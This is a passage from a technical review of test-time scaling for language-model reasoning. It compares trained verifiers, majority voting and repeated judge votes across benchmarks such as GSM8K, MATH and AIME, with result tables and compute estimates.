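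Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this in real verifiers. They prompted language models to score solutions to GSM8K problems from 0 to 10 and averaged five scores per solution. On one problem, several of these judges gave almost identical accuracy up to three candidates and then diverged. Across the whole test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well as judges with few candidates, but their accuracy differed with more.

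Fitting a smooth curve to early results can also mislead. Iyengar fitted a power law to the first 32 samples per problem, using a simulated verifier with a false positive rate of about 10%. At larger K, up to 8,192, its forecasts were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points because it kept predicting growth after accuracy had levelled off. Forecasts based on the success formula were off by 1.9 points. But for top-score selection with a coding agent and up to 16 attempts, the power law was off by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the formula. The formula-based forecast depends on the distribution of the highest scores, which is hard to estimate from the six attempts per bug that it used.

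Measuring the accuracy curve directly takes many generated answers. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, point out that a developer who picks the best K (the number of samples per question) from a measured curve has looked at every point, so the error margin has to hold for the whole curve at once. For 100 questions and K up to 64, 6,400 answers are enough to estimate the curve, but guaranteeing every point to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 192,000 answers with a standard method. Their own method needed 79,133. It uses fewer because it returns to the same questions in every round, so differences between questions do not add noise.

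The same rare candidates are part of the reason accuracy at K = 64 is hard to certify. An evaluator first has to rule out any kind of high-scoring answer that is too rare to have appeared so far but common enough to change the result.

The gains that the extra precision would reveal are often small. Sarkar and Baichoo found that, across 185 sets of scored answers, the median best-of-K curve was within about three points of its highest value by K = 10. So a flat curve up to K = 64 is common, but it doesn't prove that accuracy stays flat at K = 10,000. To check, a developer can draw one large pool of samples and label its highest-scoring candidates as correct or incorrect.

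### When more samples can close the gap

For the problem with p = 0.3, suppose the verifier with f = 0.05 was trained on wrong solutions and the one with f = 0.3 was not. With two candidates, the trained verifier succeeds with probability 0.46, and the untrained one needs three candidates to beat it, at 0.48. With three candidates, the trained verifier reaches 0.59, which the untrained one cannot match however many candidates it has.

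Enough extra samples will close the gap whenever the alternative's accuracy ceiling is higher than the accuracy the trained verifier reaches. This is most likely when the trained verifier has a small budget, when the problems are easy, or when the untrained selector's errors are mainly rejections of correct solutions. With an exact checker that accepts at least some correct solutions, the ceiling is 1 on every problem the generator can solve. A majority vote can close the gap only if the correct answer is the most common one on enough problems.

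If accuracy levels off too low with extra sampling, the developer has to improve the selector or raise p, for example with a better generator or longer reasoning. The formulas don't imply that training on wrong solutions will improve the selector. A verifier trained only on obvious mistakes may still give its highest scores to convincing ones, and accuracy would then level off no higher than before as K grows.

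## What happened when the two were compared side by side

The ideal experiment would use the same generator and candidate solutions throughout, train one verifier with wrong solutions and another without them, and compare both with a majority vote as the number of candidates grows. The early studies of trained verifiers ran parts of this experiment, and researchers have since repeated some of the comparisons with newer models.

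### The first trained verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues compared their verifier with a single attempt by a fine-tuned generator, not with a majority vote over the same samples. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier of the same size chose one. This did slightly better than one attempt by the 175-billion-parameter model. Any sensible use of 100 samples would probably have produced some of this gain, since majority voting also improves on a single attempt.

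The verifier helped only when there were enough training problems. Cobbe and colleagues think that with a small set, the verifier memorised the right answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning. For example, if 100 sampled solutions all answer the same problem about Andy's walk to the market, a verifier can lower its loss just by memorising that the answer is 40.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy beyond 400 candidates to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. They got better results by taking a majority vote among the highest-ranked candidates. With 100 candidates, voting worked best among the top three to five, and with 3,200, among about the top 30. Voting therefore worked best after the verifier had discarded at least 95% of the candidates.

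Pairing a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly. If so, training on labelled mistakes helped the verifier rank solutions without teaching it to follow their reasoning.

### What V-STaR compared

The 2024 study of V-STaR addresses the question more directly because it includes a majority vote. Hosseini and colleagues used LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA, two families of open models from Meta, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained on GSM8K for mathematics and MBPP for programming. Every system except plain fine-tuning had a budget of 48 sampled solutions per training problem, but the systems used those solutions differently.

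| System | Training data for the generator | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | The dataset's own solutions | None |
| Verification | The dataset's own solutions | Verifier trained on 48 samples per problem, right and wrong |
| RFT | Also the correct ones among 48 samples | None |
| STaR (modified) | Also the correct ones from three rounds of 16 samples | None, or a majority vote |
| One-round V-STaR | Same as RFT | Verifier trained on all 48 samples |
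| V-STaR | Same as modified STaR | Verifier trained on all samples from the three rounds |

For V-STaR, the researchers fine-tuned the original base model afresh in each round but trained the verifier only once, at the end, using DPO.

With 64 candidates per test problem, V-STaR scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher than modified STaR and the verification baseline in mathematics, and 4 to 12 points higher in programming. It also did better on HumanEval and 150 easy problems from MATH, which were outside its training sets. But V-STaR had 64 attempts at each problem and modified STaR had one, so comparing those two gives little evidence about the choice of selector.

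The comparison with majority voting is fairer because the votes came from the modified STaR generator, which was trained on the same kind of data as V-STaR's generator. On GSM8K, the verifier was far more accurate than the vote with up to 64 candidates. Its lead shrank slightly with more, but the vote did not overtake it. V-STaR's accuracy had nearly stopped rising by 16 candidates, so even the largest votes in the test were probably less accurate than the verifier with about 16.

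The one-round version also levelled off at about 16 candidates, and the gap between it and full V-STaR stayed about the same as the number of candidates grew. More sampling at test time did not make up for the less varied training data. The extra rounds also improved the generator, so the wrong solutions don't explain the whole gap. On MBPP, Hosseini and colleagues measured the verifiers and generators separately and found larger gains from successive verifiers than from successive generators. A fourth round added only 0.3 points.

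Hosseini and colleagues also trained a classifier in the style of Cobbe and colleagues on the same solutions as the one-round verifier. On GSM8K it did not make good use of more than four candidates, and on MBPP it did worse than the DPO verifier with more than 16 candidates. Training on wrong solutions is therefore not enough if the verifier learns poorly from them. The problem may not be classification in general, since the original GPT-3 classifier kept improving up to 400 candidates. To save compute, Hosseini and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains only a small set of added weights. This may have hurt the classifier more than the DPO verifier.

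The main limitation is that V-STaR differs from the vote in two ways that could explain its lead. It uses a second model to help it choose, and that model has learned from wrong solutions. No system in the study had a verifier trained only on correct solutions, so the results do not show how much each difference contributed.

### Scores learned from correct solutions

Likelihood is the natural choice for the missing baseline. It scores each candidate solution by the probability that a model fine-tuned on correct solutions assigns to it. V-STaR's verifier is this kind of scorer before its first DPO update, because at that point it is just the model fine-tuned on the dataset's own solutions.

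On GSM8K, 2,000 updates substantially raised the verifier's best-of-64 accuracy. The model's size and the ranking rule stayed the same, so having a second model cannot explain the rise. The training pairs included new correct solutions as well as wrong ones, so the wrong solutions may not account for all of the gain. The same updates made the model worse at solving problems, which suggests it was learning something other than how to write a good solution.

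Newer tests confirm that likelihood is a poor way to select solutions. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) ranked 16 candidates per problem by their average log-probability per token. Selecting this way was less accurate than majority voting, by 8.3 points for candidates from an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B and by 11.7 points for candidates from a fine-tuned version. The most probable solution was often short and confident but wrong. The researchers also tried five other methods that needed no verifier training, including votes weighted by probability and asking the model to check its own work. None beat majority voting by three points, the threshold for success they had set in advance.

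*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the average probability of the tokens in the final answer with the score from a two-layer probe of the generator's internal activity, trained on right and wrong answers. On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, the probability score ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 78% of the time, and the probe did so 88% of the time.

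Scoring each answer by its share of 64 votes gave 85%, and weighting those votes by probability added only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues had also found that weighting made little difference with PaLM in 2022. These percentages compare answers across different problems, so a score can do well partly by being higher on easy problems. They do not directly measure how well the score ranks answers to the same problem.

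These scores are simple, and a better positive-only scorer may exist. One option is to divide a solution's likelihood by its likelihood before fine-tuning, which could reduce the preference for short and familiar wording. Another is self-certainty, which favours solutions where the generator's next-token predictions were sharply concentrated. But the scorers these studies tested give no evidence that a model can learn to spot convincing mistakes from correct solutions alone.

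### Votes and verifiers with newer generators

The geometry study divides its training data the same way V-STaR does. Its generator, a Qwen2.5-7B model, was trained on 4,901 correct solutions, and a verifier of the same size was trained on 31,701 solutions, both correct and wrong. Each selector then chose from the same candidates. The table shows accuracy on 441 hard problems and on an older set of 184, whose candidates came from earlier versions of the generator. In the weighted vote, each candidate's vote is weighted by a power of its verifier score.

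| Candidates | 441 problems: plain vote | Weighted vote | Coverage | 184 problems: plain vote | Weighted vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7% | 25.7% | 25.7% | 35.9% | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 32.9% | 37.6% | 33.7% | 40.8% | 44.0% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 36.8% | 49.5% | 38.6% | 46.2% | 55.4% |
| 8 | 33.1% | 37.9% | 60.3% | 42.9% | 50.0% | 67.9% |
| 16 | 33.6% | 38.0% | 68.9% | 42.9% | 53.4% | 79.4% |

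On both sets, a plain vote over 16 candidates beat the weighted vote over two candidates but did not beat it over four. Increasing the plain vote from 8 to 16 candidates added half a point on one set and nothing on the other, so a much larger plain vote would probably not have matched the weighted one. The verifier mattered less on easier problems, where the weighted vote over 16 candidates scored 69.8% and the plain vote 67.4%.

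The verifier helped most when correct answers were rare. If the right answer appeared only once among 16 candidates, the plain vote never chose it. Choosing the candidate with the highest verifier score found it 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. If the right answer appeared at least three times, the plain vote was right 70% of the time and the top-scoring candidate 68%. Weighted voting did best on these problems, at 76%, but it found only 5% of the right answers that appeared once. Training on wrong solutions thus helped the verifier recognise some correct solutions whose answer appeared only once, but it still missed most of them.

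The verifier may have learned from its training labels to recognise right answers more than sound arguments. The researchers took one solution with the right final answer for each of 195 problems and asked GPT-5.4 whether the given facts supported the solution's reasoning. GPT-5.4 approved only 12. Human reviewers checked 20 of the verdicts and agreed with all of them, though about 12% of the rejections concerned diagram details that the written description left unclear. Most of the "correct" training examples may therefore also contain faulty reasoning.

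Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Their prompted judge was the same model, which read all 16 solutions and picked one without any training for the task.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Vote over 4 | Probe, best of 4 | Vote over 16 | Prompted judge, 16 | Probe, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
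| MATH | 67.6% | 70.5% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.1% | 44.8% | 47.3% | 46.8% | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| AMC 12 | 39.7% | 42.9% | 48.6% | 44.8% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| AIME | 27.5% | 32.5% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 35.6% | 44.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 24.3% | 26.3% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 29.6% | 31.8% |

On MATH, the easiest benchmark, a vote over 16 samples matched the probe with four samples, but it was less accurate than the probe on the other four benchmarks. With 64 samples, voting was still the least accurate method on every benchmark. The prompted judge came close to the probe on OlympiadBench but was nine points behind it on AIME, where it did no better than the vote.

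The probe also took little compute to train. Kim and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each of 288 problems, including the validation problems, for 18,432 in total. Training such a small network on them added little compute. On the four harder sets, the probe saves at least 12 samples per question compared with voting. At 12 per question, the savings match the number of solutions sampled for its data after about 1,500 questions.

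A trained verifier can make better use of extra samples when it judges them together than when it scores them one by one. Kim and colleagues trained another small verifier to read the model's internal activity for all the candidates at once, so that it could learn when agreement between answers suggested they were correct. On problems from the AMC 12, an American school competition, it scored 58.7% with 64 candidates, while the best verifier that judged each candidate separately scored 55.2%. With four candidates, it had no clear advantage.

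The 2024 pattern therefore holds for a small reasoning model. The size of the advantage is uncertain because Kim and colleagues limited each solution to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a model of this kind. When a solution reached the limit, they still prompted the model for an answer, so some of the probe's lead may come from detecting answers based on unfinished reasoning. The results also provide little evidence about the largest current models, which judge solutions much better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model does.

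### Where plain voting catches up

Sampling does better when the verifier works outside the field it was trained in. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, used as the generator, with a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained to judge steps in mathematical solutions. The pair was tested on two mathematics benchmarks, on science and commonsense questions, and on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The last column of the table shows a method in which the verifier also guides the generator as it writes.

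| Benchmark | Plain vote, 5 | Weighted vote, 5 | Plain vote, 25 | Weighted vote, 25 | Guided writing, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4% | 38.6% | 38.7% | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| ScienceQA | 59.0% | 61.5% | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.9% | 43.2% | 46.6% | 49.8% | 54.5% |
| Knights and Knaves | 54.6% | 51.4% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 64.5% |
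| Compute per MATH problem (trillion operations) | 9 | 52 | 45 | 253 | 290 |

The second and third columns are the most useful to compare, because 25 plain votes take slightly less compute than five votes with a verifier. Voting with the verifier scored 1.5 points higher on MATH and tied with plain voting on OlympiadBench. Plain voting scored 1.9 to 4.6 points higher on the other three benchmarks. For a developer with only a mathematics verifier and science questions to answer, drawing more samples was the better use of a small compute budget.

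This depends partly on the verifier being almost five times as large as the generator. A small probe would take far less compute, though it might not transfer any better. Going from 5 to 25 samples also raised the plain vote's accuracy on MATH by only 1.3 points, so even more samples seem unlikely to bring it to the 80.5% that the weighted vote reached with 25.

In guided writing, the generator proposes the next step of a solution and the system decides whether to keep it. The decision uses two scores between 0 and 1. The first, V, is the verifier's estimate that the step is correct. The second, Q, estimates whether the solution so far will lead to the right answer. To train Q, Fadeeva and colleagues sampled ten continuations from each partial solution and used the share that reached the right answer as the label, so Q learned from failures as well as successes. The system accepts a proposed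 step with probability

w = (V · Q)^α

where α controls how much the scores matter. Suppose two steps both have V = 0.9, but one has Q = 0.8 and the other Q = 0.4. With α = 1, the system accepts them with probabilities 0.72 and 0.36. With α = 10, the setting in the table, the first step is about a thousand times as likely as the second to be accepted, but both probabilities are small. If the system rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of the five at random, with weights proportional to w/(1 − w). It repeats the whole process to write five solutions, which then vote.

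This method averaged 63.1% over the five benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for the weighted vote over 25 complete solutions, and used about 15% more compute. Unlike a weighted vote, which can choose only among solutions the generator has already written, it can find solutions the generator would rarely write on its own.

Beam search relied heavily on the same verifier, repeatedly keeping the partial solutions with the highest step scores. It averaged 46.0%, below the 47.9% of a single unguided attempt. It helped on MATH but did badly on the three benchmarks outside mathematics. On smaller samples of problems from OlympiadBench and ScienceQA, its accuracy fell as the search grew. The random choices in guided writing and the final vote both reduce the damage that a wrongly scored step can do.

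### The number and quality of wrong solutions

A verifier may not need many labelled problems if it can build on a capable generator. Kim and colleagues varied the number of problems used to train the probe from 56 to 448, with 64 solutions to each. On AIME, the average squared difference between the probe's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes fell from 0.083 with 56 problems to 0.081 with 224, then stayed the same with 448. The numbers of right and wrong solutions increased together, so the test doesn't show how many wrong ones the probe needed.

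Choosing the training solutions more carefully has had mixed results. Hosseini and colleagues trained a verifier in every round and kept only the eight correct solutions it scored highest out of 64 samples, along with a limited number of wrong ones. This gave no substantial gain on MBPP. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* reports on a verifier trained to rank the candidates for each problem against one another instead of judging each alone. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on a subset of the newer hard problems but fell by 9.2 points on the older hard set.

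The accuracy of the error labels seems to matter somewhat. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a system that checks mathematical proofs with two models. The first lists possible errors in a proof, and the second, the validator, decides whether each is serious enough to invalidate the proof. They trained the validator, based on gpt-oss-120b, on 784 serious errors from invalid proofs and 903 false alarms or minor problems from valid ones.

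The list of possible errors for an invalid proof can also include false alarms, so labelling them all as serious would teach the validator some mistakes. To avoid this, Nie and colleagues gave an untrained copy of the validator the reference answer and had it judge each possible error five times. They kept an error for training only if the copy judged it serious at least three times. They then repeated the training without this audit. The table shows the share of invalid proofs each version rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

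| Proofs | Untrained validator | Trained without the audit | Trained with the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 70.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 84.7% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 58.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

The audit improved the average result on all three sets, but only by about three of the 58 invalid Putnam proofs and about one proof on each of the other sets. Training without the audit still achieved three quarters of the full gain on the Putnam proofs, so imperfect labels were useful.

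This is also the best evidence here that learning about errors can still help a fairly large reasoning model. It helped a lot on Putnam problems, which resemble much of the training data, but only a little on research problems. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already caught nearly every invalid proof for which the first model had listed a real error, so there was little left for training to improve.

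## Whether repeated verifier votes can replace verifier training

A language model that writes out its reasoning can reach a different verdict each time it checks the same solution. A developer can therefore use extra compute to run an untrained judge many times on each candidate and average the verdicts. If the average were accurate enough, the developer would not need to train a verifier. Running a classifier repeatedly doesn't help, because it gives a solution the same score every time.

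Zhang and colleagues used averaging in 2024 with verifiers trained to write a check and then answer "Yes" or "No". With V votes, the score of a solution y to a problem x is

r(x, y) = (1/V) · Σ P(Yes | x, y, cᵢ), summing i from 1 to V

where cᵢ is the i-th written check and P(Yes | x, y, cᵢ) is the probability of "Yes" after that check. They usually set V to 32.

In one example, a solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. A classifier trained on grade-school problems gave this solution a score of 0.827. A verifier trained on the same problems, which wrote out its checks, gave it an average score of 0.438. The results probably varied between checks, so a single check might well have accepted the solution, but the average is low enough to rank it below most correct solutions.

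### A trained verifier against a stronger judge

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether repeated votes could make up for a verifier's lack of training. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. The trained verifiers were Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters, which had learned from up to 16 correct and 16 wrong solutions to each training problem. The untrained verifier was Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is more capable than any of the Gemmas.

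The trained verifiers improved with more votes, and two votes were enough to beat a single check written without random sampling. At all three sizes, they beat the judge with the same number of votes. With the 9B verifier and 32 votes, the system solved 93.4% of the problems, compared with 73% for a single attempt by the generator. That gain comes from sampling, training and voting together, so the comparison with the judge is better evidence about training.

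Gemini 1.0 Pro also wrote the training checks. While writing them, it had access to another solution that reached the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the checks whose verdict matched the label. The small verifiers that later beat Gemini 1.0 Pro as a judge had therefore learned from checks made with extra information. Gemini 1.0 Pro did not have this help at test time, and sampling its verdict 32 times did not supply the missing information.

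The wrong solutions may not explain the whole advantage, because the Gemma models were also trained to write correct solutions, which improved their verification. All these models are also weak by current standards.

### Random errors and shared errors

Majority voting removes a judge's random errors but reinforces its consistent ones. With many votes, the majority will almost certainly reject a wrong solution that the judge accepts 30% of the time and accept one that it accepts 70% of the time.

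Iyengar works out when this helps a system that accepts or rejects each candidate by majority vote and submits an accepted one at random. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false positive rates with one vote, and T_V and F_V the rates with a majority of V votes, where V is odd. The accuracy ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, so V votes lower it exactly when

F_V / F₁ > T_V / T₁

That is, votes do harm if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

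In Iyengar's example, the judge accepts wrong solutions at two different rates. For 60% of them, it votes to accept on 75% of calls, and for the other 40%, it does so on 5% of calls. It accepts 90% of correct solutions on every call and rejects the rest on every call. A single vote therefore accepts 47% of wrong solutions, while a majority of very many votes accepts 60%, and the true positive rate stays at 90%. If 40% of candidates are correct, the ceiling falls from 0.561 with one vote to 0.500 with the majority.

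The ceiling can rise even when the false positive rate increases. Suppose the wrong solutions stay the same, but the judge accepts each correct solution on 60% of calls. With enough votes, the true positive rate rises from 60% to 100%, and the ceiling rises from 0.460 to 0.526. The intermediate values show that this takes many votes.

| Votes per candidate | Ceiling if the judge always accepts 90% of correct solutions | Ceiling if it accepts each correct solution on 60% of calls |
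|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.561 | 0.460 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.459 |
| 9 | 0.513 | 0.461 |
| 99 | 0.500 | 0.521 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.526 |

How the system combines the votes matters as much as their number. Suppose it submits the candidate with the highest average vote, as Zhang and colleagues did, and has many candidates and many votes on each. If the judge accepts the same 90% of correct solutions on every call, those solutions average 1 and the most convincing wrong ones average 0.75, so accuracy approaches 100%. If the judge instead accepts each correct solution on 60% of calls, correct solutions average 0.6, below the convincing wrong ones, and accuracy approaches zero. Both results are the opposite of those under majority voting. A developer can't tell which rule is better without knowing how often the judge accepts particular right and wrong solutions.

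Iyengar measured the effect on real judges by sending each call to one of eight language models at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the share of wrong solutions accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The first increase is proportionally larger, so the condition for harm holds. In practice the harm was negligible, as the system's accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. A third of the wrong solutions were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, which explains why further calls had so little effect.

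On GPQA, nine judge calls cut the acceptance of wrong solutions by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. Even on GPQA, the extra votes were not always the best use of compute. When a judge call took as much compute as generating a new solution, always using nine calls fell 3.8 points short of the best allocation on average, while always using one fell 2.6 points short.

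### How much evidence another vote adds

Shared errors also limit how much a larger panel of judges can help. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of k judges is about as informative as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

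As k grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so with these correlations a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6 or 4.8 independent judges. Each panel combined different models, and repeated calls to a single model probably share more errors.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors and choose a voting method. For a verifier, that set would have to include wrong solutions labelled as wrong, because the developer couldn't measure false acceptances without them. A system that isn't trained on wrong solutions may therefore still need some to choose its voting method.

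Strong reasoning models also make the same errors across repeated judgements. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, though all 48 had critical errors. Neither taking a majority of five judgements nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution fixed this. Newer models may catch these particular errors.

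Repeated votes can still catch far more invalid proofs than a single verdict. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares ways of using gpt-oss-120b to catch invalid proofs while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Under that limit, a single verdict caught none of the invalid Putnam proofs, and 16 votes caught 38.4%. On the competition proofs in Hard2Verify, voting raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 54.4% to 69.2%.

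However, Nie and colleagues' two-model system did better even before training, at 70.4% and 84.7%, and beat voting at every matched token budget. Asking about one possible error at a time therefore used compute better than repeating a general question. Training the validator then cut the compute needed for the same detection rate to about a quarter.

### Votes instead of a larger judge

A developer could also use a larger model as the judge instead of adding votes. Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek compared these options in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which studies reward models for all kinds of requests, including reasoning problems. Their 27-billion-parameter model writes its own criteria for a request, criticises each response against them, and scores it from 1 to 10. The system repeats this and adds up each response's scores. Repetition reduces noise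 and allows finer distinctions, since 32 scores from 1 to 10 can add up to any whole number from 32 to 320.

The trained model averaged 69.9 over four benchmarks with one run and 71.0 with 32 runs, while an untrained LLM judge averaged 67.8. In this comparison, training added about two points and the 31 extra runs added about one. The researchers also trained models with up to 671 billion parameters and found that running the 27B model repeatedly could improve performance more than using a larger model.

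This is evidence that repeated votes can replace a larger model, but the voting model had already been trained on its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning gave it a reward of 1 for ranking the best response first and −1 otherwise. The researchers also trained a second model on right and wrong judgements to guide the vote, because some runs produced poor criteria or critiques. This guided vote did better than adding up the scores.

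### Training a verifier on its own better-informed checks

The strongest recent case for training comes from systems in which the verifier's comments guide the next attempt. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) studies a loop in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the generator revises it. The loop stops at the first acceptance or after 20 rounds. A false positive is especially harmful here because it ends the search with a wrong answer.

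The method relies on models often finding an error more easily when they can compare a solution with a correct one. Two copies of Qwen3-8B check the same candidate, but only one, the teacher, sees a reference solution. The other, the student, writes a check, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the text. Training also rewards the student when its verdict matches the label. At test time, the student works without the reference.

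The generator solved each training problem less than 20% of the time, so most of the candidate solutions were wrong. Even so, a verifier trained only to give the right verdict improved the loop just slightly, and one fine-tuned on the teacher's finished checks didn't improve it at all. Wu and Raghunathan think fine-tuning failed because that verifier learned to continue the teacher's text but had to continue its own at test time.

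The test used about 150 mathematics problems that the generator solved occasionally and about 150 that it had failed in all 32 attempts. Accuracy on the first set reached 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one, which also raised accuracy on the harder set to 5.5%. With the untrained verifier, accuracy soon stopped improving although the scores it gave kept rising. More rounds were producing incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

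The difference was larger on science questions.

| Questions | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally solved | 11.5% | 11.4% | 42.4% |
| Never solved in earlier attempts | 1.5% | 2.1% | 21.0% |

One of the mathematics problems shows the kind of error the untrained verifier missed. The task was to find the limit of a sequence that starts with the numbers 1 to 2020, where each later term is the average of the previous 2020 terms. The generator took the plain average of the first 2020 numbers and answered 1010, and the untrained verifier accepted this. The correct answer is a weighted average, 1347, because the later starting numbers stay in the averaging window longer and so count more. The trained verifier rejected the generator's answer, with the explanation that repeated averaging changes the limit.

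The untrained verifier also sometimes rejected a solution and then argued in its comments that the answer was right. Training made the comments more useful, but they were still sometimes incoherent. On a problem about a slow watch, the trained verifier correctly rejected the solution, then called an elapsed time of 140 hours wrong and gave 140 hours as the correct figure.

Each call in this loop judges a new revision, so the experiment doesn't test repeated votes on one candidate. Wu and Raghunathan did compare revision with ordinary resampling, giving both the same number of solutions. The trained verifier did better than the untrained one in both settings, for all three generators they tried. More checking with the untrained verifier did not make the accepted solutions more reliable.

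### When votes beat more candidates

The simplest alternative to verifier votes is to use the same compute to draw more candidate solutions and take a majority vote over their answers. Singhi and colleagues compared the two approaches on a sample of 128 MATH problems. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to verify its own solutions and gave each solution up to 32 verifier votes.

With 32 votes per solution, the verifier needed a quarter as many solutions as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. But when the compute for those votes was included, it needed eight times as much compute. Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so the verifier could eventually overtake it, but a gain of 3.8% took 128 times the compute.

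The same pattern appeared with other models and tasks. In the table, both compute figures are multiples of what majority voting used.

| Generator and verifier | Task | Compute to match majority voting | Compute for the gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
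| QwQ-32B, untrained | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |

The last two rows support the case for votes, since larger models improved on majority voting without any verifier training. Training might have improved the results further, but Singhi and colleagues did not train verifiers from those models.

A trained verifier based on Llama-3.1-8B matched the accuracy of an untrained one with up to 16 times less compute, and its best accuracy was higher. For this small model, repeated votes could therefore replace some of the training, but they took much more compute and didn't reach the trained verifier's best accuracy. The training data included checks that GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solutions, so some of the advantage came from a stronger teacher model.

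If the difference is this large, training soon saves more compute than it uses. The researchers generated 30,000 solutions and up to 120,000 checks. If a check is twice as long as a solution, and fine-tuning takes three times as much compute as generation, then generating this data and fine-tuning on all the checks three times would take about as much compute as generating 3.5 million solutions with the 8B model. A trained system with eight solutions and 32 votes on each uses the equivalent of 520 solutions per question. An untrained one that needed 16 times as much compute would use 7,800 more, so training would save compute overall after about 450 questions. GPT-4o's checks took more compute than the 8B model's would have, but even if they took 50 times as much, training would save compute overall after just under 2,000 questions.

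Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing budget C between the number of solutions S and the number of votes per solution V. For the trained Llama verifier, the best choices followed

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

With ten times the compute, a developer should draw about 3.7 times as many solutions and give each about 2.5 times as many votes. For the trained Qwen verifier, the number of solutions should grow as compute to the power 0.75, and the number of votes per solution as compute to the power 0.32. For the untrained 70B judge, the exponents were 0.69 and 0.43. In all three cases, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of votes per solution. These rules come from experiments with at most 128 solutions and 128 votes per solution, so they may not hold for much larger budgets.

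### A cheap scorer instead of many written checks

Verifier training can also remove the need for written checks. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier on solutions from ten language models. They discarded problems whose ten solutions were all right or all wrong, which left 11,420 problems, and trained the classifier to score each correct solution above each wrong one for the same problem.

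The classifier then scored solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The table shows accuracy with 32 candidates per question.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Plain vote | Highest score | Weighted vote | Vote with a penalty for rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 66.6% | 60.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
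| LiveBench Math | 62.1% | 67.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 65.0% | 65.6% |

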